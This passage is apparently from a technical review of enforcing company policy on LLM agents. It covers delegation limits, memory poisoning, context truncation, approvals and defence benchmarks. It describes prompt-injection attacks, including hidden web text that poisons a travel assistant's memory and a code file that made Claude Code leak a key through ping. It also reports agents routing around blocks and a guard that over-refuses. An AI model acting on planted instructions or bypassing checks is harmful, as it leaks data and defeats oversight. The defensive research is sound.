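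Ravindran and Deochake implemented the policy as logical rules, as ordinary code and as a prompt for a language model. All three versions gave the right answer in all 20 scenarios. When the researchers removed the rules about combinations from the ordinary code, it still judged all 12 single calls correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight sequences. Without the explicit rules in its prompt, the language model's accuracy fell to 75%, mostly because it blocked permitted actions.

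The perfect scores are weak evidence, because the researchers designed the scenarios and the rules together and the sequences were short. The results without the combination rules are more useful, since they show that the single-call checks could not replace them. The GitHub rule depends on the order of the two actions, so it would block an update even if it contained nothing from the database. More precise tracking of influence could allow that update.

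### Evidence on required steps

Blocking bad calls doesn't ensure that an agent completes a procedure. In one telecom company's policy, an agent that collects an overdue payment has to:

1. confirm that the bill is overdue
2. check the amount
3. send the customer a payment request
4. tell the customer to look for it
5. take the payment only after the customer accepts
6. verify that the bill is paid before telling the customer so

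A check on the payment call could cover everything up to step 5, but that call is over by step 6. More generally, *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) proves that even a perfect check limited to certain actions can keep a procedure valid only if every possible first mistake is one of those actions. A later check may block the next action, but it can't undo a step the agent took too early.

The PolicyGuide system first uses a language model to convert the written policy into a graph of steps, each with a condition for completing it. The researchers checked these graphs by hand. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second model reads the conversation history, finds the first incomplete step for each open request, and gives the agent instructions for what to do next. Ordinary code stores the position in the graph. The software also removes the first unauthorised data-changing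 call in each turn.

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide with GPT-5.4 on τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service tasks that Sankar and colleagues used for LeanGuard. They counted a task as reliable if the agent succeeded in all four attempts:

| Domain | Requirements that depend on order | Reliable tasks, no guide | Reliable tasks, PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4.7% | 46.0% | 62.0% |
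| Shop | 3.6% | 59.6% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 54.0% | 19.3% | 61.4% |

The improvement was largest where order mattered most, and the small difference for the shop could be due to chance.

On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, the researchers tested the graph and the verifier separately and together. The agent was reliable on 25.0% of tasks with neither, 32.5% with only the graph in its prompt, 35.0% with only an outside verifier that used the plain policy text, and 67.5% with the graph and verifier together. The agent needed both an explicit procedure and an external way to track its place in it.

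Two of the researchers also wrote a checklist of the order these tasks require and applied it to 160 runs in each condition. With PolicyGuide, the agent reached the right result by a valid procedure in 56.2% of runs, compared with 17.5% without it. When the unguided agent got the right result, it had followed every required step only 35.4% of the time. A test of the final result alone would therefore miss most of the unguided agent's procedural breaches.

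PolicyGuide guides the agent but doesn't guarantee compliance. The verifier is a language model and can misjudge whether a step is complete. An agent that immediately repeats a blocked call can get it through, and the run continues if the verifier fails. The guide cost $0.34 to $0.56 per task and made conversations take more than five times as long. For a payment, a company should add an exact check that the agent can't bypass by retrying.

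### What ordinary workflow software already does

Companies have long used software to enforce spending limits, required approvals and separation of duties. Kurady and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring a whole process isn't new, and Peng and Wu build on existing database methods. Running totals, reservations and records of who did what work for agents with little change.

Agent workflows differ from conventional ones mainly in where the checks go. In a conventional workflow the designer fixes the order, so a check between two steps runs every time. An agent chooses its next step during the run, so it may skip the step with the check, repeat the step after it or reach the same result with another tool. The company therefore has to attach the check to the action and state what must be true before the action runs. A rule such as "take a payment only if the customer has accepted a request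 for this bill" still works when the agent changes the order, unlike "take the payment after step 4". As with every enforcement point, the company also has to prevent the agent's own code from bypassing the checked tool.

Conditions are also harder to evaluate. Conventional software can check whether someone ticked a box, but an agent may have to work out from a conversation whether a customer consented. Applying an exact rule then depends on a model's interpretation of that conversation. A company can avoid this by having the customer confirm on a form that saves the answer directly to the record.

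When blocked, an agent looks for another way to finish, whereas a conventional workflow usually stops with an error. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a restriction can push an agent onto a path nobody anticipated. The denial should therefore include the missing requirement, and the software should limit how often the agent may try again.

If a procedure never varies, the company can keep its conventional workflow and use the model only within single steps, such as reading an invoice. The company then needs no rules about the order of steps, because the model doesn't choose it. An agent is better suited to diagnosing a telecom fault, where the result of each test on the customer's phone determines which test should come next.

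## Keeping policy in force across agents, memory and shortened context

A label or a running total protects a company only if the software still has it when the agent acts. These records can get lost when one agent passes a task to another, when a new session starts from an earlier session's notes, or when software shortens a long history to fit the model's context window.

### Delegation and the confused deputy

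Delegation can easily turn an agent into a confused deputy, acting with privileges that the requester lacks, because each agent usually logs in to its tools with its own account. Suppose Dan isn't allowed to open the price file, but his warehouse agent can ask the finance agent questions. He asks about prices, and the warehouse agent passes the question on. The finance agent then calls the file-reading tool without identifying Dan as the requester, and the tool checks only the finance agent's account before returning the prices.

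In SARC, Besanson deals with this by letting a delegated action use only the permissions that everyone in the chain shares. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is the person who made the request and *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the agent that finally acts, the permissions available to that agent are

auth<sub>*k*</sub> = authority(*p*<sub>0</sub>) ∩ authority(*p*<sub>1</sub>) ∩ … ∩ authority(*p*<sub>*k*</sub>)

Adding another agent to the chain can remove permissions but never add any. Dan can't open the price file, so no agent can open it for him. This only works if the tools check the reduced set of permissions that comes with the call rather than the agent's own login.

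Now suppose that Ana gives a task to the finance agent, which may read finance data and send email. It delegates part of the task to a research agent, which may search the web and send email:

| | Read finance data | Search the web | Send email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finance agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Research agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Research agent, working for the finance agent | No | No | Yes |

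The only action still allowed is sending email. The research agent, which reads pages written by strangers, gains no access to finance data. The finance agent can't reach the web through another agent either, which matters because a search query can reveal a price to someone outside the company.

The remaining permission can still do harm, because the finance agent could include prices in the message that hands over the task, and the research agent could then email them to anyone. The message therefore needs the label of everything that may have influenced it. The software also has to compare the scope of each permission, not just its name. If the finance agent may email only staff, the same limit should apply to the research agent while it works on this task.

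Rules can also be lost when one agent hands a task to another. If a rule against outside email covers the finance agent but not the research agent, the finance agent can have the research agent send the message. Besanson calls this constraint laundering and requires each agent to inherit the rules of the agent that called it. If the receiving agent lacks the facts that a rule needs, such as the list of approved vendors, SARC applies the rule at the last point in the chain where those facts are available. That may be too early, because a check before the hand-over can cover the task but not the email that the research agent later writes. A shared enforcement point with access to the vendor list could check the email itself.

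### When intersection blocks useful work

The finance agent probably called the research agent because it could not search the web itself. Under the intersection rule, the research agent can't search on its behalf either. SARC aborts a workflow when the agents have no permissions in common, but these two share email, so the task would go ahead and fail at the first search. Specialised agents will often run into this, since they are used precisely because their permissions differ.

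Besanson allows a looser rule for actions that involve several people. By default all of them must authorise the action, but a company can declare that any one of them is enough, for example by letting any senior clinician approve an emergency exception. The looser rule affects only the authority at the start of the chain, so it can't restore a permission that a later agent lacks.

A better option is for the company to split the task so that both agents work directly for Ana. The research agent's chain then contains only Ana and itself, so it can search the web, and the finance agent can read the finance data. Ana or ordinary software combines the results, because a coordinating agent placed between Ana and the two agents would itself need both permissions. The company could also separate the right to use a tool from the right to request its use. For example, it might let the finance agent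 request a web search on a product name from a short, fixed list, but not write its own query. This is a deliberate exception to intersection, and it is fairly safe because a choice from a short list can reveal very little.

Besanson's experiments simulate a single purchasing agent. They don't show how often intersection would stop legitimate work in a company with many agents.

### Two compliant agents and one broken rule

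Intersection can miss a breach in which every agent stays within its permissions. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank with an information barrier, a rule that separates advisers who learn about pending deals from traders. The advisers' agent reads deal data it is allowed to see, then delegates a task to the traders' agent. The advisers' agent then holds both the restricted data and the traders' agent's answer, which may contain information related to the deal. The request itself could also do harm, because if the advisers suddenly ask about one company's shares, the traders might infer that a deal is coming.

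To catch this, the policy engine keeps one ledger for all the bank's agents, recording which side's data each agent has used and who has delegated work to whom. Once an agent has used data from one side, the engine blocks any step that involves the other, so it would block the delegation in this example.

The ledger also has to record what comes back when an agent delegates a task, because a helper that opens restricted data may include some of it in its answer. Kaptein and colleagues say it is an open problem how much of the helper's history to pass back, but they would return at least the highest sensitivity level it reached and any barrier tags it picked up. In the implementation they describe, updates to the ledger take a moment to reach every running agent, so a check could miss a breach when many agents act at once. Making every agent wait for the latest version would prevent this but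 slow them down.

*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared record built for a similar problem. In its example, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses the result in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. Each step looks ordinary, and the sales agent may have no record that the report contains payroll data.

OpenAgentFlow intercepts actions just before they take effect. It converts each one, whether a tool call or a tap on a phone screen, into a common format that includes the agent, the target and the content. A single enforcement point checks every action. When a monitored source returns a sensitive value, the enforcement point stores the value and its source for the rest of the session and compares later outgoing content with the stored values. This lets it recognise a phone number from the contacts list in an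 email that a different agent wrote. These exact checks don't rely on agents' claims about where their data came from. A less exact check, based on meaning, handles cases that fixed rules and matching don't resolve.

On 1,220 cases based on AgentDojo, the system caught 96.6% of unsafe actions and wrongly intervened in 2.0% of safe ones. AgentDojo's tasks involve one agent at a time, so these results don't cover the payroll example. Matching might well fail there, because a budget report is likely to contain a total rather than individual salaries. FORGE would mark the report as dependent on payroll data whatever figures it contained, but it would also block more harmless messages. Like FORGE, OpenAgentFlow can't check actions that bypass its enforcement point.

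### Memory across sessions

Many agents store notes about their users and past tasks for later sessions. Text from a web page can get into these notes, and the agent may then treat it as fact long after the page has left the prompt, a problem called memory poisoning.

ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a Forcepoint demonstration with a travel assistant that remembers preferences and booking instructions. The assistant used a browser tool to read a web page that contained text hidden from human visitors. The software extracted all the text on the page and gave it to the model in plain form, and the assistant stored part of it as a trusted fact. When a user later asked for travel advice, the assistant recommended a fake provider that the attacker had chosen.

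An ordinary injection ends with the session, but a false memory can resurface months later, according to Forcepoint. By then it may appear in the prompt beside preferences the user really did express, with nothing to distinguish them. The demonstration shows that such an attack can work, but not that anyone has used it on a real company.

Forcepoint proposes giving each new memory a risk score before the agent stores it. The software could then reject a risky memory, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user to confirm it. But like any screening by content, such a score can miss a plausible falsehood. It would be safer to mark everything from a web page as untrusted, whatever its score.

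SPA, the system by Girrens and Wang, keeps such a mark between requests. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains a hidden instruction and an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". The hidden instruction could change the agent's plan. Even if the plan is correct, the agent could send the money to the attacker's account.

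SPA handles the two requests like this:

1. On Monday it stores the invoice as three linked items: a description, the contents and the security label.
2. On Tuesday the planning model receives the user's request and the description, but not the contents. It writes a complete plan before any tool runs.
3. Software follows the labels through the plan. It rejects the payment if the account number comes from the untrusted invoice and the payment tool requires trusted data.
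4. If a plan passes, for example because it only shows the user the amount due, the software fetches the contents with Monday's label still attached.

The hidden instruction never reaches the planner, and the account number never reaches the payment tool. SPA also doesn't give the planner the reason a plan failed or allow another attempt, because repeated attempts might eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes. But the design depends on the description being trustworthy. If the software copied it from the invoice's title, an attacker could use the title to send instructions to the planner.

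Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo-MQ, their version of AgentDojo in which later requests depend on results from earlier ones. With label checks on, the attack they tried succeeded 0.2% of the time, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of this loss came from the integrity checks, as it did on the original AgentDojo. Hiding the stored contents seems to account for little of it. When a later request needed a stored result that was available, the agent retrieved it 89.9% of the time with label checks and 95.4% without them.

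Memory needs confidentiality labels as well. If the agent keeps one memory for the whole company, a price it stores while working for Ana could later appear in an answer to Dan. A stored list of permitted readers would prevent this, but the list can go out of date, for example when Ben changes departments and loses access to the price file. The software should therefore check both the list and the source's current permissions.

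### When software shortens the history

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, and operators often set a lower limit to save time and money. When a run exceeds the limit, the software drops older messages or replaces them with a summary. Summaries can omit the facts behind a decision, as in the insurance cases, and can also omit the rules.

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes three ways an agent's software can fail to preserve a policy when it shortens the context. Suppose Ana tells the agent halfway through a task, "Send this vendor nothing until Ben approves." The software may cut the sentence, weaken it in a summary to "be careful when emailing the vendor", or keep it but lose track of which vendor Ana meant. An attacker could cause any of these by filling the history with text, but a few long tool responses can do it by accident.

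Where the rule sits in the prompt matters a great deal. Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded runs from two systems for building agents, AutoGen and OpenHands, with the policy either in a protected system message or among the ordinary messages. He then increased the pressure on the available space, on a scale from 0.5 to 3. These are the results for one method of shortening the history in each system:

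| System and position of the policy | Policy survived at 0.5 | At 0.75 | At 1 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, system message | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, ordinary message | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, system message | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, ordinary message | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The operator's standing rules are usually in the system message, so they would survive this kind of cut. Restrictions added during the task, like Ana's, are much more likely to be lost. The replay doesn't show how often real applications leave important rules among the ordinary messages.

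It is less clear that losing the policy text makes agents behave worse. In one test, Santos-Grueiro gave models a neutral request and access to an unsafe tool. The policy was missing or had changed meaning in 20 of the 90 completed runs, but no model proposed an unsafe action in any run. The tool descriptions always contained indirect hints about the policy, so the models may have inferred what to avoid.

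A smaller test with three open-weight models compared 21 pairs of runs. The models proposed an unsafe action in 38.1% of runs without the policy and 28.6% of runs with it, a difference of 9.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −19.0 to +33.3). When the final request conflicted with the policy, unsafe proposals were instead 9.5 points less common without the policy (interval −33.3 to +14.3). Both intervals include zero, so the test doesn't show whether removing the policy made the models more likely to propose unsafe actions.

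The clearest sign of harm comes from document-sharing tasks, where agents disclosed a secret in 4 of 24 runs without the policy and in none of 24 with it. Santos-Grueiro does not treat this as proof that the missing policy caused the disclosures, because the two groups of runs also differed in how the prompt was prepared.

### Keeping the rules in the prompt, and outside it

An earlier version of *Ghost in the Context* tested one remedy, reserving space for the rules and repeating them near the end of the prompt, on three small models with very short prompts. A well-structured summary had already provided most of the benefit. Compared with that summary, the remedy changed the share of replies that respected every rule by −0.1 percentage points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.5.

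It is more useful to check, before each call to the model, that all the applicable rules fit. Without this check, software included as many of these rules as it could, and in 25 of 48 test cases it called the model with an incomplete set. With the check, it stopped in those 25 cases and continued normally in the other 23. Selecting the applicable rules first was important, because software that required all of the company's rules to be included stopped in all 48 cases. Santos-Grueiro also proposes a more elaborate design, ControlCapsule, but measured no advantage over using exact copies of the applicable rules with this check.

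Agents can propose unsafe actions even when the prompt contains the complete policy. In supplementary tests on six closed models, restoring the exact policy text reduced unsafe proposals from 28.0% to 13.7%. In a similar test on three small open-weight models, unsafe proposals rose from 25.0% to 34.5%. A monitor outside the prompt blocked all of these proposals, with or without the policy text. This is unsurprising, since the monitor applied the same formal rules that defined an unsafe proposal. Still, if a company keeps its policy outside the context, shortening the history can't remove the rule that decides whether an action goes ahead.

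The facts the rule needs must also be stored outside the prompt. If the software replaces the vendor's document with a summary, it must still treat the context as untrusted. Ben's approval and the day's spending belong in a database, where summarizing can't alter them. Requirements that need the model's judgement, such as the tone of a reply, still belong in the prompt, and these are the rules that most need reserved space.

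### What has to travel with a hand-over

Whenever content or work passes to another agent, a later session or a shortened prompt, the software should carry four things across:

| What travels | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Untrusted; only Ana and Ben may read it | The next agent emails the prices, or pays into an account named in the vendor's document |
| Origin | The vendor's document, read in Ana's session | The document proves false, and nobody can find the notes that came from it |
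| Remaining permissions | Send email to staff | The next agent acts with all the permissions of its own account |
| Remaining budget | $70 of today's $250 | The next agent starts again with a full $250 |

If the purchasing agent gives two helpers the same $70 allowance, they can spend $140 between them, so the software should divide the allowance and reserve a share for each. Permissions can also shrink after a hand-over. In SARC, withdrawing a permission from anyone in the chain also withdraws it from every agent further along. When an agent uses a note that has been in memory for months, the software should work out the permissions again.

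Besanson's SARC also records, for every action, the full chain of people and agents, who planned it, who carried it out, the tool, the permissions in force and the rules that the software checked. A helper's entries stay in the record unchanged, because a summary such as "the agent decided to pay" would hide who had authorised the payment. The enforcement software should keep this record itself and attach it to the content by reference. If the details were only in the prompt, a model could leave them out of its message to the next agent.

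## Granting exceptions and asking for approval

Ana next asks the agent to connect the company's purchasing system to a vendor's ordering service by following the vendor's online manual. Once the agent has read the manual, which is outside text, the trusted-action check blocks every call that would change the purchasing system, so the agent can't do the job.

A manual is hard to tell from an attack because both contain a stranger's instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this to a web page that loads a script from elsewhere. Browsers run such scripts but restrict what they can reach. Similarly, an agent must be able to let particular untrusted text influence particular actions while keeping the checks on for everything else.

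### Endorsement and declassification

Endorsement is an authorised decision to treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. Declassification is an authorised decision to release selected restricted data more widely. Endorsing the manual would let the agent change settings by following its steps, but the agent still couldn't send the vendor any prices. Declassifying a price would allow the agent to send it, without making the vendor's instructions any safer to follow.

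These decisions usually belong to different people. Whoever is responsible for the purchasing system should decide whether to endorse the manual, because a bad step would damage that system, and whoever is responsible for the prices should decide whether to release them. Ana's permission to read the price file doesn't entitle her to share its contents.

Outside content can't grant itself either exception, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* requires a policy to authorise any relaxation. A digital signature on the manual could help the person who decides by proving who published the text, but not that the steps are safe or correct.

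### Extracting one typed value

The narrowest exception lets a single value through. If Ana only wants the expiry date of the vendor's offer in her calendar, a quarantined model can read the document and return only a date, so none of the vendor's sentences reach the planner.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy system that does this with a separate branch of the agent's conversation. The agent fixes the form of the answer before the branch reads anything untrusted. Software checks the answer against that form and discards the rest of the branch. The answer may be a true-or-false value, a number within set limits, a choice from a closed list or a value in a fixed format, but not free text.

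A date within the next year is one of 365 options, so it carries at most about 8.5 bits, which is too little to contain an instruction. But the vendor chooses which date the agent reports, and a false early deadline might rush Ana into accepting the offer. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore keep the value untrusted unless the company has explicitly decided to trust it. Before deciding, the company should consider the worst value that the form allows. It can probably tolerate a wrong calendar entry, but not a wrong account number on a payment.

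A typed answer can also leak a secret. If the branch has read the price file, even a yes or no to "Is this offer cheaper than what we pay now?" reveals something about the company's prices, so the answer keeps its confidentiality label.

### Approving one call

When the agent needs more than a single value, a person can approve one tool call. In APPA, this approval is called a "ruling" and applies only to the exact call that the software shows, including its arguments. If the agent changes the recipient or the text of an email, it needs a new ruling.

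A ruling doesn't change any labels. After the email is sent, the context is still untrusted and the prices are still restricted, so sending the same email again would need another approval.

The company decides in advance which restrictions each approver may waive. An approver can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. A model may make poor decisions, but it can't waive anything outside the limits the company set.

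### Endorsing a document or granting a rule for one task

Approving calls one at a time becomes tedious when a task needs many of them. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten things to do, where the user could approve ten calls or endorse the email once. Endorsing the email saves nine interruptions, but the user has to spot any malicious item at the start, because the software won't show another prompt when the agent reaches it.

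Alternatively, the company could set a rule for the task. The rule might let the agent change the settings for this one vendor's orders while it follows the manual, but not make payments or edit other vendors' records. The rule should expire when the task ends. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites two systems that reuse approvals. Conleash reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its arguments. Janus can turn a single decision into a broader rule, but its tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not suit the next.

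Some agents ask for wider access partway through a task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes such requests in Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The agent may be asking because of something it has just read, so the user should compare the request with the original task before agreeing.

Users often grant far more than a task requires. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding agent, Claude Code, had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which is almost the same as allowing any command.

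### Break-glass access

Break-glass access is an emergency override that takes effect immediately, and someone reviews it afterwards. Suppose the company's main supplier fails on a Sunday, and a replacement needs the internal price file to fill an urgent order. Nobody from the data team is available, so the manager on duty uses the override to release the file.

Only a named person, never the agent, should be able to use the override. The manager should give a reason, and the override should cover only this file and this recipient and expire within hours. The manager should also confirm the emergency by some means other than a document the agent has read, since an attacker can invent one.

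The software should alert the data team at once and record every call made under the override. APPA's log would suit this because it matches each exceptional call to the ruling that allowed it. Reviewing the calls on Monday can discourage misuse and may lead to a better rule, but it can't take back prices that were already released. An override therefore makes sense only where waiting would probably do more harm than a mistaken release.

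### How APPA recovers from a block

An agent that receives only a refusal has to guess what to do next. APPA instead gives it a list of the routes that the company's policy allows:

- complete a missing step, such as recording legal clearance before sending contract terms
- obtain a ruling for this call
- pass the data through an approved program that removes sensitive details or assigns a missing label
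- do the reading in a separate branch, so that the main conversation keeps its label

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more documents can never clear a block caused by a label. Without the list, an agent might keep searching for a document that would allow the call.

In one example, an agent fetches a customer's support ticket, which only staff may see, and then wants to file a public bug report. It can still file the report if it reads the ticket in a branch that returns only approved fields. But if it reads the ticket in the main conversation, it can't post anything publicly for the rest of the run unless a ruling allows it.

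The agent has to start the branch before it reads the ticket. A branch inherits the label of the main conversation, so an agent that has already read a secret can't open a clean branch to escape the restriction. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo its outside effects, such as an email it sent.

APPA also checks each call against the label that the context would have after the call. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential file and emails it in a single call. If APPA checked only the current label, it would allow the call, and the label would reflect the confidential data only after the email was sent.

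Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated office tasks. With three models, the agent completed 88% to 90% of its runs, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. When the researchers removed the list of routes, the completion rate for GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 88% to 35%. Without branches, it was 56.5%. No attack succeeded in either case. The lower completion rates show that the recovery routes account for much of the completed work.

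The researchers designed Bench-Corp to test APPA's mechanisms, so these results are a poor guide to other workplaces. APPA did much better than FIDES on Bench-Corp, but the FIDES policies the researchers wrote left out several restrictions that the tasks tested. On AgentThreatBench, an existing benchmark, APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of runs, and no attack succeeded in any of the 720 runs. With every model, APPA completed fewer memory tasks than one of the two FIDES configurations.

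### Measuring autonomy

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison makes strict defences look worse than they are. Researchers typically count how many tasks a defended agent completes without help, then compare that with the count for an undefended agent that may take any action. In practice, many companies would require a person to approve the undefended agent's consequential tool calls, so a fair comparison would also count those approvals.

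They propose two measures. Let *v*(τ<sub>*i*</sub>) be the number of calls in the run for task *i* that need a person's approval. The human-in-the-loop load is the total over the tasks that the agent completes:

load = Σ *v*(τ<sub>*i*</sub>)

TCR@*k* is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* approvals per task, so TCR@0 is the share it completes without any approvals.

Prudentia, their agent that plans around the policy, can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving the calls that follow. The researchers left out declassification because whether to release private data depends too much on the particular call.

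The table gives the average load on the AgentDojo tasks over five repetitions:

| Model | Approve every consequential call | One label for the context | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 39.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia took the policy into account when planning and needed less than a fifth as many approvals as FIDES. It completed 72.7% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 57.1% for FIDES and 35.1% for the agent that asked about every consequential call. With GPT-4o, however, FIDES needed fewer approvals than Prudentia and completed more tasks without any. Prudentia seems to depend on a model that can reason well about the rules.

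The load leaves out tasks that the agent failed, although a user would see prompts during those too. It also counts endorsing a whole email the same as approving one call. No people took part in the experiments. The researchers assumed that a reviewer would approve the calls a task needed and stop any that came from an attack.

### How carefully people review requests

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, since most of the requests are probably harmless.

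In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue.

Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and people might be more careful with their own files, though probably not after dozens of prompts.

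Yan's study suggests that letting people write the rules doesn't solve the problem. The study had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action, another decided only on those that an automated reviewer passed to them, and a third began by writing rules for four kinds of action.

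The third group chose "ask me" for 81.4% of their rules, which put off most decisions until the agent acted. They then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided everything. People in the group with the automated reviewer approved 46.1% of the excessive actions, even though the reviewer had flagged all seven. The comparison with the third group is imperfect because its members saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them, and Yan recruited some of them later without random assignment. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so an operator can't rely on users to notice that their oversight is weak.

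*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares commercial agents with research proposals and finds that the main alternative to constant approval prompts is often an automated reviewer that users can barely control. An operator can at least prompt users less often by asking only when an exact rule has failed.

### Approving an action does not clear the path

Even a careful reviewer may review the wrong step. Suppose the agent copies a false account number from the vendor's document into the company's vendor register. A week later it proposes a payment, and the approval prompt correctly shows an account number from the register. Ana approves the payment. The false number stays in the register, so every later payment to that vendor will also go to the thief.

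Kaptein and colleagues argue that approval settles whether one action is acceptable now, but the agent's path to that action may already contain a violation. An attacker can also lead the agent to the approval prompt through a series of harmless-looking steps. They therefore treat approval as one step that a policy can require after checking the path.

Approval also offers no protection against calls that don't require it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which asked for approval before many network commands but let `ping` run without it. Hidden instructions in a code file made the agent read a secret key and send it out as part of the address that `ping` looked up.

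### What the reviewer needs to see

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had turned approval prompts off. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever the script contains.

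For the email at step 7, a useful prompt would give Ana the full message and these facts:

| What she needs to know | In this case |
|---|---|
| Effect | The message goes to an outside address, and nobody can recall it |
| Origin | The vendor's document and the internal price file may both have influenced it |
| Labels | Untrusted; only Ana and Ben may read it |
| Rule | The data team forbids sending prices outside the company |
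| Her request | She asked for a summary sent to herself |
| Scope of approval | This message, to this address, once |

The enforcement software should fill in these facts from its own records. If the agent wrote the explanation, a hidden instruction could make it describe the email as a routine confirmation. Kolluri and colleagues likewise recommend showing labels and origins, because an attacker can't alter the labels.

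Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. Otherwise, if Ana rejects the email, the agent might try to send the same prices through the vendor's web form. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may just be tired, so ten approved emails to a vendor shouldn't automatically create a rule that allows the eleventh.

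### Ana's choices after the block

Ana never asked for the email at step 7, so she should refuse it and let the agent finish her summary. But suppose she does want to write to the vendor, and the agent's draft quotes internal prices to argue for a discount. The software blocks the email, and she has three options.

Ana can take the prices out, most safely by starting a new run that receives only her own wording and reads neither file. The resulting email passes both checks. Deleting the figures from the existing draft is not enough, because a sentence such as "your offer is 12% above what we pay now" would still reveal a price. The draft also keeps its label, since both files may have influenced it.

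Ana can seek approval for the message as it stands. Approving it is a declassification, so the data team has to do it unless the team has already authorised Ana to. The approval should cover the exact message as well as the recipient, or the agent could send the rest of the price file to the same address. Because the vendor's document may have influenced the draft, the approver also has to accept the message as something the company wants to say.

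Ana can instead ask the data team to change the rule, for example to let the agent send this vendor the prices of the products the vendor supplies. The trusted-action check would still block this draft, so she would have to approve it or have the agent write it in a run without the vendor's document.

| Choice | What the agent may send now | What it may send afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the prices | A new email without them | Nothing more than before; the software still blocks any email with prices |
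| Approve once | The exact message, to one recipient | Nothing more than before; even an identical email needs a new approval |
| Change the rule | An email with the listed prices, if it also passes the trusted-action check | Any later email that fits the new rule, until the data team withdraws it |

A changed rule also applies to colleagues who never saw Ana's reasons for the change. If one of them asks the agent to write a routine email to the vendor, and the agent misunderstands and includes the listed prices, the software will no longer stop it.

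## Testing the combined policy

A changed rule can affect tasks that nobody had in mind when they changed it. Ana's company therefore has to test its whole policy before the agent goes into use, and again after every change. It needs five measurements, because a bad policy can do well on any one of them:

| Measurement | What to count | A bad policy that would score well |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | Attacked runs in which the attacker's goal comes about | One that blocks every action |
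| Legitimate tasks completed | Tasks finished correctly, with and without an attack | One that allows every action |
| Good actions wrongly blocked | Denied calls that the company's written policy permits | One that allows every action |
| Approvals requested | Requests to a person for each completed task | One with no approval step |
| Delay | Added time per task, in typical runs and in slow ones | One that ends most tasks at the first step |

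### When one number misleads

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, tested guards, which are models that review each step an agent plans. They used Agent Security Bench, which pairs 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attacker's instructions. The agent ran on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, inside the researchers' own framework, TRIAD:

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded (direct / indirect) | Tasks completed under attack (direct / indirect) |
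|---|---|---|
| None | 86.96% / 99.49% | 0.00% / 1.57% |
| TS-Guard | 9.75% / 4.24% | 1.33% / 0.59% |
| Tri-Guard | 11.57% / 6.05% | 60.83% / 61.59% |

TS-Guard had the lowest attack success rate of the three, but with it the agent almost never finished the user's task and refused to continue in about nine runs out of ten. TS-Guard did not cause most of the failures to finish, since the agent completed almost no tasks under attack even without a guard.

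Adding TS-Guard to GPT-5.1, a stronger agent, reduced attack success under indirect injection from 27.43% to 3.50%, but it also reduced task completion from 70.42% to 52.28%.

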